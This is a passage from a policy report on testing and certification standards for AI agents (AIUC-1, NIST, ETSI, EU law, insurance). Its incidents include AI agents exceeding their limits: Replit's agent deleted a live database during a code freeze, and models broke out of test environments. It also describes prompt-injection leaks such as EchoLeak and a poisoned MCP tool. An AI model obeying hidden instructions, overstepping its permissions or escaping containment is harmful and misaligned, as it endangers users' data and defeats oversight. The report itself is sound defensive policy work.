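The requirements also don't specify how long the testers must spend or how much they must know about the agent's defences. The audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scenarios differ and whether the testers adapt them to each agent, since testing with published attacks can make a vulnerable agent look secure.

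A quarterly test can also miss changes made between tests. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its purchasing agent a week after the outside test. AIUC-1 requires approval for choosing a new model, so the company must test the new version itself, but the outside testers might not see it for almost three months.

Other changes might not even prompt an internal test. The approval list covers the choice of model, material changes to the system's main instructions, adding or removing guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other material changes, such as a 10% shift in evaluation results. It doesn't mention new tools or wider permissions, although AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that both should prompt a reassessment. A new payment tool could let an attacker steal money as well as documents without changing the purchasing agent's evaluation scores. AIUC could fix this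 by copying its own longer list into the standard.

### How well it covers the recurring failures

AIUC-1 gives the most attention to leaks through hidden instructions. Besides the adversarial test and the input filter, it includes measures to detect suspicious inputs, clean up outputs and block unsafe web addresses. These would make a leak like EchoLeak harder but might not stop it, because the stolen data left through a trusted Microsoft service. The tool-call test might also miss such a leak, since Copilot put the data in its answer instead of sending it with a tool. A tester would need to check every route for leaks, including links and images.

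To prevent excessive permissions, AIUC-1 calls for companies to limit each agent's data to what its task requires, restrict the agent to approved services and cap the transactions it can make. The tool-call test then shows whether the agent can exceed its authority, but the company decides what that authority is. The standard doesn't make clear whether an assessor should check only the agent's credentials or also the user's instructions. Replit's agent, for example, had credentials that let it delete the live database, but the user's instructions included a code freeze. An assessor who checked only the credentials could have recorded the deletion as permitted, while one who also checked the instructions would have recorded a failure.

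Coverage of compromised tools is weaker. Companies should let agents call only approved functions and approved MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Monitoring an approved tool's definition for unauthorised changes is optional (a "may"), as is scanning outside packages for known vulnerabilities. Approval alone isn't enough, because a tool can become harmful later, as the postmark-mcp package did after its harmless early versions. Monitoring the definition could have missed this, since a tool's code can change while its definition stays the same, and newly added theft wouldn't be a known vulnerability that a scan could find.

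The July version covers connections between agents and other systems in more detail. Agents and the services they connect to should verify each other's identity and encrypt their traffic. Protecting messages between agents from alteration is optional. These measures can stop an impostor from connecting, but they don't help when a trusted service passes on a malicious instruction.

Two other requirements are especially relevant to coding agents. The first requires companies to keep passwords and access keys out of generated code and store them securely, for example by fetching a key only when a tool needs it instead of leaving it in the text the model reads. Under the second, the code an agent writes should use safe patterns by default, such as parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, and the agent should avoid risky dependencies, for instance by checking that a package exists before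 recommending it. Neither requirement has its own outside test, though an adversarial tester could try to make an agent reveal a key.

None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements obliges a developer to seal off the environment in which it trains or evaluates a model, even though failures to do so led to the largest incidents of 2026. Its requirements on deployment and agent permissions are useful for deployed products, but they wouldn't have made anyone check the network in the Anthropic or Meta tests. Kvist and Dattani cited breakouts from test environments when they argued for incident-based standards, so a requirement to seal off those environments would be an obvious addition.

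### Do incidents change the standard?

Schellman said in February 2026 that the adversarial scenarios are "derived from real-world incidents". If so, AIUC already does part of what its founders propose, by turning one company's failure into a test for others. But the July requirements don't name any incident, so outsiders can't tell from them which failures led to which tests. CISA's catalogue of exploited software flaws is easier to check because each entry identifies a particular flaw.

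According to its public changelog, in the first quarter of 2026 AIUC merged a requirement to document changes into a broader one on accountability, and transparency reports into another requirement. Revisions can therefore reduce the number of requirements as well as increase it. But these changes only combined overlapping paperwork, so they don't show that AIUC would drop a test when an attack stopped working.

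The standard makes companies learn from their own experience. They should review their attack detection every quarter, look for patterns in incidents and update their lists of risks. But it doesn't require them to report incidents to AIUC or to other certified companies. Kvist and Dattani argue that companies can't learn enough from their own agents, so this is a notable omission. AIUC can learn from its quarterly tests and insurance claims, but a company that isn't a client may never hear about those failures.

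The rules on records could also limit what AIUC learns. A company should log inputs, processing steps and outputs, but it is optional to record the exact tool calls, the work passed to other agents and the approvals people gave, or to make the log tamper-evident. Pustozerova and colleagues say an incident report should contain much of this optional information. Without it, investigators might not be able to tell which safeguard failed.

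### One company in several roles

Under AIUC's certification model, an outside auditor examines the company's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, also offers audits of operational controls for the scheme.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises three concerns about this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The first is scope. The standard doesn't define "AI agent," so vendors can choose which products to submit and which tools and data flows the audit includes. A vendor could certify a simple assistant and then sell a more powerful one, and an inattentive buyer might assume the certificate covers both.

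AIUC has partly addressed this by describing the standard as applying to identified systems and publishing a method for deciding which requirements apply. It also proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the Financial Stability Board and warned that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has set up the product safely. Buyers still have to check whether the certificate covers the version they're buying. Zeltser recommends that they ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

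Zeltser's second concern is that vendors choose their own auditors. Audit firms want repeat business, so an AIUC-1 auditor might examine the paperwork less closely. He notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC reports, which accountants issue on companies' internal controls. The pressure to keep clients affects the audit more than the technical testing, because AIUC does the testing itself.

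AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November, after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Observing an audit is a reasonable way to check a new auditor's competence, but AIUC owns the scheme and does the checking itself, whereas certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, need accreditation from an outside body.

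Zeltser considers the third concern the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser sees the closest precedent in credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality site, also cautions that a single small company drives the standard.

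AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. Credit rating agencies lacked this incentive, since they could collect a fee without bearing the loss on a bad bond. But AIUC has the incentive only for certified agents it also insures, and only for harm the policy covers. Losses may also come years after AIUC has earned the certification fee. The reply would be more convincing if AIUC published how many certified agents it insures, how much of each loss it bears and how often it refuses a certificate.

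AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testing methods or assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC-1 as long as AIUC runs all of the standard's technical tests. If AIUC's testers overlooked a type of attack, every certified agent could have the same weakness. Letting independent laboratories run some of the tests would reduce this risk and allow AIUC to compare their results with its own.

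The standard may gain some outside support from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA had partnered with AIUC. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), their offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used report on a service company's controls. This could make the certificate more familiar to buyers and bring auditors under stronger professional rules. The partnership doesn't by itself separate the testing from the insurance, and Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body two weeks later.

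Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 replaces a test of an agent. Zeltser explains that SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. A company could do well on both and still sell a purchasing agent that sends contracts to strangers. But he recommends that buyers look for ISO 42001 alongside AIUC-1, because they can learn little from a successful test about how the company will manage the agent afterwards.

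### What NIST has started

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, published on Mondaq, lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the work, which includes meeting with industry and looking for gaps in existing standards. NIST intends the resulting guidelines to be voluntary.

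The initiative didn't require any company to test anything, so the same article goes too far in claiming that the launch turned the risks of agents into a compliance obligation. Large customers or regulators could later adopt NIST's guidelines, as they have adopted its earlier work, but someone would first have to write a specific requirement.

Part of the initiative deals with identity and authorisation, the subject of a concept paper that was open for comment until 2 April. An agent that accepts meetings or buys goods for someone needs to prove which agent it is, who sent it and what it may do. Better identification would help a company give each agent only the access it needs and trace its actions afterwards. But an agent with valid credentials could still obey a hidden instruction, so better identification can't replace a prompt-injection test.

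NIST is also drafting control overlays for agents. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The plan includes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents that work together. The catalogue already has a control for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, but each organisation can choose how often to do this. An overlay could make this control more useful by setting a minimum frequency and naming prompt injection as one of the attacks to try. If it only repeated the general control, a company could comply by testing its network once a year without testing the agent.

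### European standards and the coverage gap

ETSI, which wrote the standard behind the default-password rule, has finished a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. It sets baseline requirements for AI systems in general, from design to retirement. It began as a British code of practice in January 2025 and became a European standard in about a year, somewhat faster than the password standard did.

The standard requires developers to test a system's security before releasing it and operators to test it before putting it into use. Developers must also treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which handles updates better than a quarterly timetable does. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that both groups use independent testers with relevant skills, so it is less strict about independence than AIUC-1. It doesn't set a regular testing interval or a maximum attack success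 rate.

It also requires companies to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, which would help with the purchasing agent's open mailbox. But because the standard covers every kind of AI system, it doesn't set out a test for whether an agent can be deceived. One company might plant hidden instructions in hundreds of web pages while another checks only for ordinary software flaws, and both could claim to have tested the system.

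A separate European draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity under the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies are writing it to help providers of high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It would be most relevant to agents that count as high-risk systems, and an ordinary purchasing assistant might not be one.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found that draft European standards substantively address only two of five categories of threat to agents. A likely reason is that the EU AI Act's cybersecurity article lists mostly attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make it err, whereas many agent failures involve tools, permissions and other systems around the model.

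The finding concerns drafts, so the committees can still fill the gaps. But a standard can cover a threat without requiring a test for it. For example, a clause could require companies to protect an agent's memory without making anyone try to plant a false instruction there. Companies could therefore have to test for fewer than two threats.

### More detailed guidance without a fixed duty

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is more like a checklist for testers than OWASP's Top 10 lists are. It states individual requirements that a tester can verify, including some for agents and their tools, and sorts them into three levels so a company can choose stricter checks for a more dangerous system. OWASP can't make anyone use the standard, and the company or its customer still has to decide who will test and when. A standards committee could borrow individual checks from the standard.

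Singapore's government published voluntary guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises companies to test whether an agent completes its task, follows policies and uses tools correctly. It also advises testing whole workflows and, when several agents work together, testing them both separately and as a group. Group tests could reveal failures that separate tests would miss, such as one agent passing a hidden instruction to another with greater permissions. As with ETSI's standard, companies choose their own thresholds.

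The table compares these documents. A company could use several of them together, for example by including OWASP's checks in the tests that ETSI's standard requires.

| Document | Status | Test or safeguard | Who tests | How often | Role of incidents in revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Private and voluntary; July 2026 version | Both; six outside tests | AIUC runs the technical tests; accredited firms audit controls | At least every three months | Some test scenarios come from incidents, according to Schellman; the requirements name none |
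| NIST overlays for agents | Draft | Mostly safeguards; could include tests | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Both | Developers and operators; independent testers recommended | Before release, before use and after major updates | No fixed procedure |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| OWASP's verification standard | Voluntary | Safeguards written so that testers can check them | The user of the standard decides | The user decides | No fixed procedure |
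| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary guidance | Recommends both | Mainly the company | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | No fixed procedure |

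## What could make these tests compulsory?

A committee that writes a good test for agents may have no power to make companies run it. Legislatures, regulators, large customers, insurers and courts have that power, but they reach different companies at different speeds. European law has the most developed system for making standards nearly obligatory, but its rules for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, federal tests of AI models are voluntary, so the first test a company is required to run may come from a contract or an insurance policy.

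### How European law uses standards

The EU AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and relies on standards for the technical detail. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the chain this requires: a law, a standard, a procedure for assessing compliance, tools for the assessment and a certification system. It notes that laws often require an assessment without specifying how to do it.

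The Act's testing rule has this gap. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A provider could choose the attack success rate as its metric and 1% as its threshold, but the Act requires neither.

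Article 15's cybersecurity rules require high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data. Indirect prompt injection fits the general duty fairly well, since an outsider's hidden text changes what the agent does. Out-of-scope actions fall outside that duty because no outsider causes them, though they could come under the Act's duties on risk management and human oversight. Article 15 doesn't name a test for either failure, so a company could test its agent against ten published attacks and argue that it had done enough.

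A harmonised standard can settle that argument. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one, assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. If the standard required 80 hours of adaptive testing for prompt injection, a provider could still use another method, but it would have to document how that method met the law. Most providers would probably run the standard test instead.

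The presumption also makes a weak standard dangerous. If the standard required only a short test with old attacks, a provider that passed it could claim the same legal benefit as one that had tested its agent thoroughly.

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company selling a recruitment agent would run the test, judge the result and sign the declaration. Biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has approved, but their providers can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the rules for the product determine who assesses it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other stand-alone systems without a new law, and doing so would be sensible if self-assessed agents kept failing.

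A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models. The office can investigate and fine a company whose group built both the AI system and the model behind it. With some exceptions, the AI Office would therefore supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model.

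### When the standards are late

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the duties were delayed partly so that companies would have the standards before the duties began. Because the law relies on standards, the committees' slow work on them helped delay it.

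*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) reports that the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, had not yet reached public consultation in early 2026. The standards bodies aimed to finish the full set of standards by the end of the year and had shortened the procedure for the six most delayed drafts. OWASP's list of agent risks and a large academic survey of attacks on agents came too late for the drafting cycle, and the working documents didn't yet reflect them. The incidents of summer 2026 happened even later, so a test based on them would probably have to wait for a revision.

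If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that don't meet the request, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Providers must then follow the specifications or justify an equivalent solution. But the Commission can use this power only while no published harmonised standard covers the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable time. Once a cybersecurity standard is in place, a new kind of attack wouldn't by itself allow the Commission to write its own specifications.

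Many agents wouldn't be subject to these duties anyway. The Act doesn't define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues show that how it applies depends on what the system does. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk, but a coding agent or one that processes invoices usually isn't. The purchasing agent that leaked a contract probably wouldn't count as high-risk, even though it has all the access an attacker needs.

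### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers more of these agents because it applies to software and connected devices whether or not they count as high-risk AI. It requires manufacturers to test their products' security regularly and to release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act would normally cover an agent that a customer installs, but it may not cover one offered only as an online service.

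The phrase "known exploitable vulnerabilities" is hard to apply to agents. Language models are known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, so a literal reading could ban any agent that reads outside text. A more workable reading would cover only specific routes that researchers have demonstrated, such as the use of a trusted Microsoft service to send data out in EchoLeak. Manufacturers would then have to close those routes before release, and testers could check that they had.

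For products that are also high-risk AI systems, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. Companies avoid a second set of checks, but they could miss attacks on the AI system if they tested only for ordinary software flaws. The European Commission's *Recital 77*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, says that the risk assessment should also consider such attacks. A recital guides how courts read a law but creates no duty of its own, so a standard would still have to set out the test.

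ETSI is writing seventeen product standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, including ones for browsers and operating systems. Companies increasingly build agents into both. A requirement to test agents with hidden instructions planted in web pages would fit naturally in the browser standard, and it would apply whether or not the browser was classed as high-risk AI.

### Laws that rely on auditors

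A legislature can require an outside audit instead of citing a standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes bills then before the Illinois and New York legislatures that would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. These audits check whether a developer follows its own protocol. If the protocol doesn't mention prompt injection, the developer can pass without testing for it. To make that test compulsory, the legislature or a regulator would have to require protocols to include it.

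Another proposal gives auditors more influence over the content of the standards. A government would license private verification organisations, each of which would write its own standard and test products against it. A company that volunteered for testing and passed would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, roughly followed this model. A separate bill introduced the same year, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

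A licensed verifier could add a test within months of a new attack, without waiting for a legislature. But verifiers would compete for clients, and an easy standard attracts more of them. The government could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but to identify one it would need to compare how often each verifier's certified agents later failed. That comparison requires incident reports, which companies are reluctant to share.

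Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a law protecting certified companies from lawsuits could lock in a standard that is premature or easy to game. The danger is greatest if certification gives complete immunity. A presumption in the company's favor that a victim can challenge is safer, because a company that knew of a serious weakness the test had missed could still lose in court.

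### Voluntary federal tests

In August 2026, following an executive order of 2 June, the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were already discussing the next steps. Developers can decline to take part, and the accord the White House reached with AI companies in September is also voluntary.

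The August tests assess what a model can do for someone who wants to hack, whereas most of the agent failures described so far involved an agent obeying a stranger's hidden text or straying from its task. A purchasing agent built on a model with poor hacking skills could still email a contract to an attacker. The results would help with one recurring failure, though, because a laboratory that knows how well its model can hack also knows how secure its test environment has to be.

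The government could quickly add a test to a voluntary framework because compliance would be optional. It could then make the test compulsory for its own suppliers by refusing to buy agents that haven't passed. Federal cloud rules already work this way. Trout and colleagues likewise recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in their purchasing requirements.

### Contracts with customers and suppliers

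A private customer can do the same on a smaller scale. A bank buying the purchasing agent, for example, could sign a contract that requires the vendor to pass a named injection test every three months and after each model change, show the bank the full results, and report any failure within five days. The bank could suspend the agent until the vendor fixed the fault. It could also add a new test at the next renewal, or sooner if the contract allowed it.

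Such a contract protects only customers with enough bargaining power to get it. If every large customer wrote its own test, the vendor might have to run twenty similar ones, so a common standard would save both sides money.

The card brands avoid this problem because nearly every online shop needs to accept their cards. Agent builders have no single equivalent, but their model suppliers come close. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on. If all three required agent builders to pass a test to use their models, the requirement could reach most builders within months, and the providers could cut off those that failed.

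The drawback is that the model suppliers also sell their own agents. They could choose tests that their products pass more easily than their customers' products do. Competition authorities might also object if three rivals agreed on common terms. Some builders would switch to models they can download and run themselves. The suppliers would be more credible enforcers if they published their own agents' results and adopted a test written by someone else. Even then, small companies might press for exceptions, as merchants did with the payment-page rules.

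### Insurance

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out why they happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how the insurer's findings could lead to new tests. The insurer investigates a claim and uses the loss to adjust its prices, while the technical findings go to the people who write standards and test methods. At renewal, the insurer can ask whether the insured company meets the revised standard. A company that doesn't may pay more or lose its cover, and one that let its certification lapse may have a claim refused.

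If several purchasing agents leaked contracts through the same trusted web service, for example, the insurers could add that service to the next round of tests. Companies that had never had a leak would then have to check for it, which is what Kvist and Dattani want standards to achieve. Both co-wrote the report, and its lead author works for their company, AIUC, which would benefit if insurers adopted the idea. The other contributors come from insurers, universities and AI developers, but according to the report they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

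Trout and colleagues acknowledge that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards, and many of the lessons may be out of date by then. They recommend that insurers require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. If investigators sent the report's findings straight to the people who write the standard, a new test could follow within months. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, whereas ISO 42001 will probably change about every five years.

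The best precedent comes from electrical safety. In 1894 property insurers worried about fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. In 1995 the organisation began studying a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a wire. It published a standard in 1996, and the national electrical code required the device in 1999. The process took four years, about half as long as the rule against default passwords. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, but wiring and appliances changed in many other ways over those years, so the device can't account for the whole decline.

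Insurance can't yet exert the same pressure on agents. Most of the risk falls under older policies that don't mention AI, so many insurers have never priced it. Some have responded by excluding AI from their policies, which leaves companies with no cover for it and no insurer asking for tests.

Insurance becomes nearly compulsory only when someone else demands it. Banks require insurance for many construction loans, and major projects stopped after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because builders could no longer get it. Customers could similarly refuse to use uninsured agents. But if insurers withdrew after one disaster, they would also shut out companies whose agents had passed every test.

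Insurance claims also miss some failures. EchoLeak had no known victims, so it would not have led to a claim or a new test. The false tip to the Philadelphia police wasted official time but probably caused no insured loss. Insurers therefore need researchers' reports and records of near misses as well as claims. Companies may resist sharing this information because they fear liability, which also discourages other incident reports.

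### Courts

A victim can also sue a company for negligence. American judges weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it could have prevented, so a company that skipped a cheap and widely used test could have trouble defending itself. The judgment would bind only the parties, but other companies would notice it, and one ruling can change what counts as reasonable care across an industry.

Trout and colleagues think a certificate will almost never decide a US case by itself. They expect courts to look to NIST's framework for AI risks more than to ISO 42001, because in cybersecurity cases judges have preferred NIST's free public framework to the equivalent ISO standard. A test that NIST recommended could therefore influence courts even though NIST can't order anyone to run it. But lawsuits take years and begin only after someone has suffered harm.

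The table compares the routes. The speeds are estimates for adding a test once the route is in operation.

| Route | Who could add a test | How fast | Whom it would bind | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies, with the Commission's approval | Years | Providers of high-risk systems | Correction, withdrawal or recall; possible fines |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Standards bodies, with the Commission's approval | Years | Makers of software products sold in the EU | Correction, withdrawal or recall; possible fines |
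| Licensed verifiers (proposed) | The verifier | Months | Companies that volunteer | No legal presumption of reasonable care |
| Federal hacking tests | The federal government | Months | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| Contracts | A large customer or a model supplier | Weeks or months | The other party to the contract | Suspension or loss of the contract |
| Insurance | Insurers and the standards bodies they use | Months to more than a year | Companies that want cover | A higher price or no cover |
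| Courts | Judges, indirectly | Years | The parties; others may follow | Damages |

### Which edition should the law cite?

A law that cites a standard has to specify which edition applies. If it cites a fixed edition, everyone can read the duty before legislators vote on it, but the duty stays the same when attackers change their methods. Suppose a law of 2027 requires agents to pass that year's edition, which tests for hidden text in emails and web pages. By 2029 attackers may prefer to plant instructions in an agent's memory, but a company whose agents passed only the 2027 test would still comply.

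A law can instead cite whichever edition of a standard is current. The test then stays up to date, but a private committee can change companies' legal duties without any elected official agreeing. Its members could make the test harder for competitors to pass or easier for themselves. Citing the current edition can also raise constitutional objections in the United States, where a federal regulation that incorporates a standard covers only the edition the government approved. The agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one.

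The EU's procedure is closer to a fixed reference. A new standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and published a reference to it. This keeps a public authority in charge but adds another delay.

The best solution is to divide the rule by how often each part needs to change. The legislature should set the duty to test, the companies it covers and the penalties. A regulator should keep the list of required tests, much as CISA keeps its list of exploited flaws, and private bodies should be able to propose additions. The regulator should consult companies before adding a new kind of test, but testers should be able to add new examples of a known attack at any time, such as a version that uses tiny text instead of white text.

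A fixed reference also does less harm the more a standard relies on adaptive tests. A rule that gives skilled testers 80 hours and a description of the safeguards can stay the same for years, because the testers bring new attacks.

### Emergency tests and expiry dates

Sometimes even a regulator's ordinary procedure will be too slow. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of a contractor's test environment, a regulator with emergency powers could have told every laboratory to check its own environments within days. The danger of acting this fast is that the rules may not last. The detailed instructions in the US pipeline rules of 2021 lasted only a year.

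An emergency rule should therefore require companies to run a test, report the result and stop any activity that fails it, without prescribing how they redesign their systems. The rule should lapse after about six months unless the regulator completes a normal consultation. That period would be long enough to collect results from most companies and see whether the fault was widespread.

Permanent tests also need expiry dates, but a test that every company passes may still be useful. Companies may pass because the test makes them maintain the safeguard, and some could drop it once nobody checks. The regulator should consider whether attackers still use the method being tested and how much the test costs. If the threat has faded, the regulator can replace an expensive test with a few automated regression tests before removing the requirement altogether.

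Certificates need to expire much sooner than the AI Act requires. A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Nannini and colleagues describe how hard it is to tell such a change from an agent's expected adaptation during use. A standard could remove much of this doubt by listing the changes that always require a new test, as AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board does.

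### Who does the testing

A compulsory test achieves little if companies can choose a lenient tester. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose which one to use, which gives that body the same incentive to please its client that critics see in AIUC-1's audits. A regulator could assign testers itself, or have a second laboratory retest a sample of agents and publish any large differences. Laboratories that repeatedly missed serious faults would lose their accreditation.

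The AI Act requires notified bodies to share relevant information about failed assessments with other notified bodies that assess the same types of AI. This could spread knowledge of a new weakness before anyone revises the standard. But the requirement only covers systems that a notified body assesses, and most high-risk agents won't go through one.

Skilled testers are also scarce, and a sudden legal duty to test could lead to long queues or superficial work. A regulator could begin with agents that move money or handle large amounts of private data. It should also protect independent researchers, who found EchoLeak without having an official testing role. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for outside evaluators, which would legally protect those who test in good faith.

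### Large companies and small ones

Large developers can afford to send staff to every committee meeting, and they may push for tests that are weak, suit their own products or cost more than a start-up can pay. EU law calls for balanced representation in standards work, but this does little for a small company that can't spare an engineer for two years of meetings. Public funding for small companies and independent experts would help more. Committees should also publish objections to each test and accept reproducible evidence of a failure from anyone.

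Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can balance these interests, because clients dislike needless requirements and insurers pay when a client harms someone else. This argument holds only where the law makes the client pay, since an insurer has little reason to support a test for harm that never leads to a claim.

The cost to small developers is a serious objection. Suppose an adaptive test takes 80 hours and testers charge $300 an hour. Each test would cost $24,000, and four a year would cost $96,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could put a two-person company out of business. Still, exempting all small companies would be a mistake, because their agents can leak a customer's contracts as easily as a large company's can.

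Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds based on a model's training cost or number of users, and advise governments to revise or replace them as circumstances change. Training cost is a poor threshold for agents, because a small company can rent a powerful model and connect it to thousands of mailboxes. An agent's abilities are a better guide, and the full adaptive test should apply to agents with all three abilities in the "lethal trifecta". A company could then avoid most of the cost of testing by removing one of them.

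Small companies that need all three abilities could reuse their model supplier's test results for the parts they hadn't changed, and pay only for tests of their own tools and permissions. The AI Act similarly lets smaller companies use simplified technical documents and scale their quality management to their size, but their high-risk systems must still meet the same security requirements as everyone else's.
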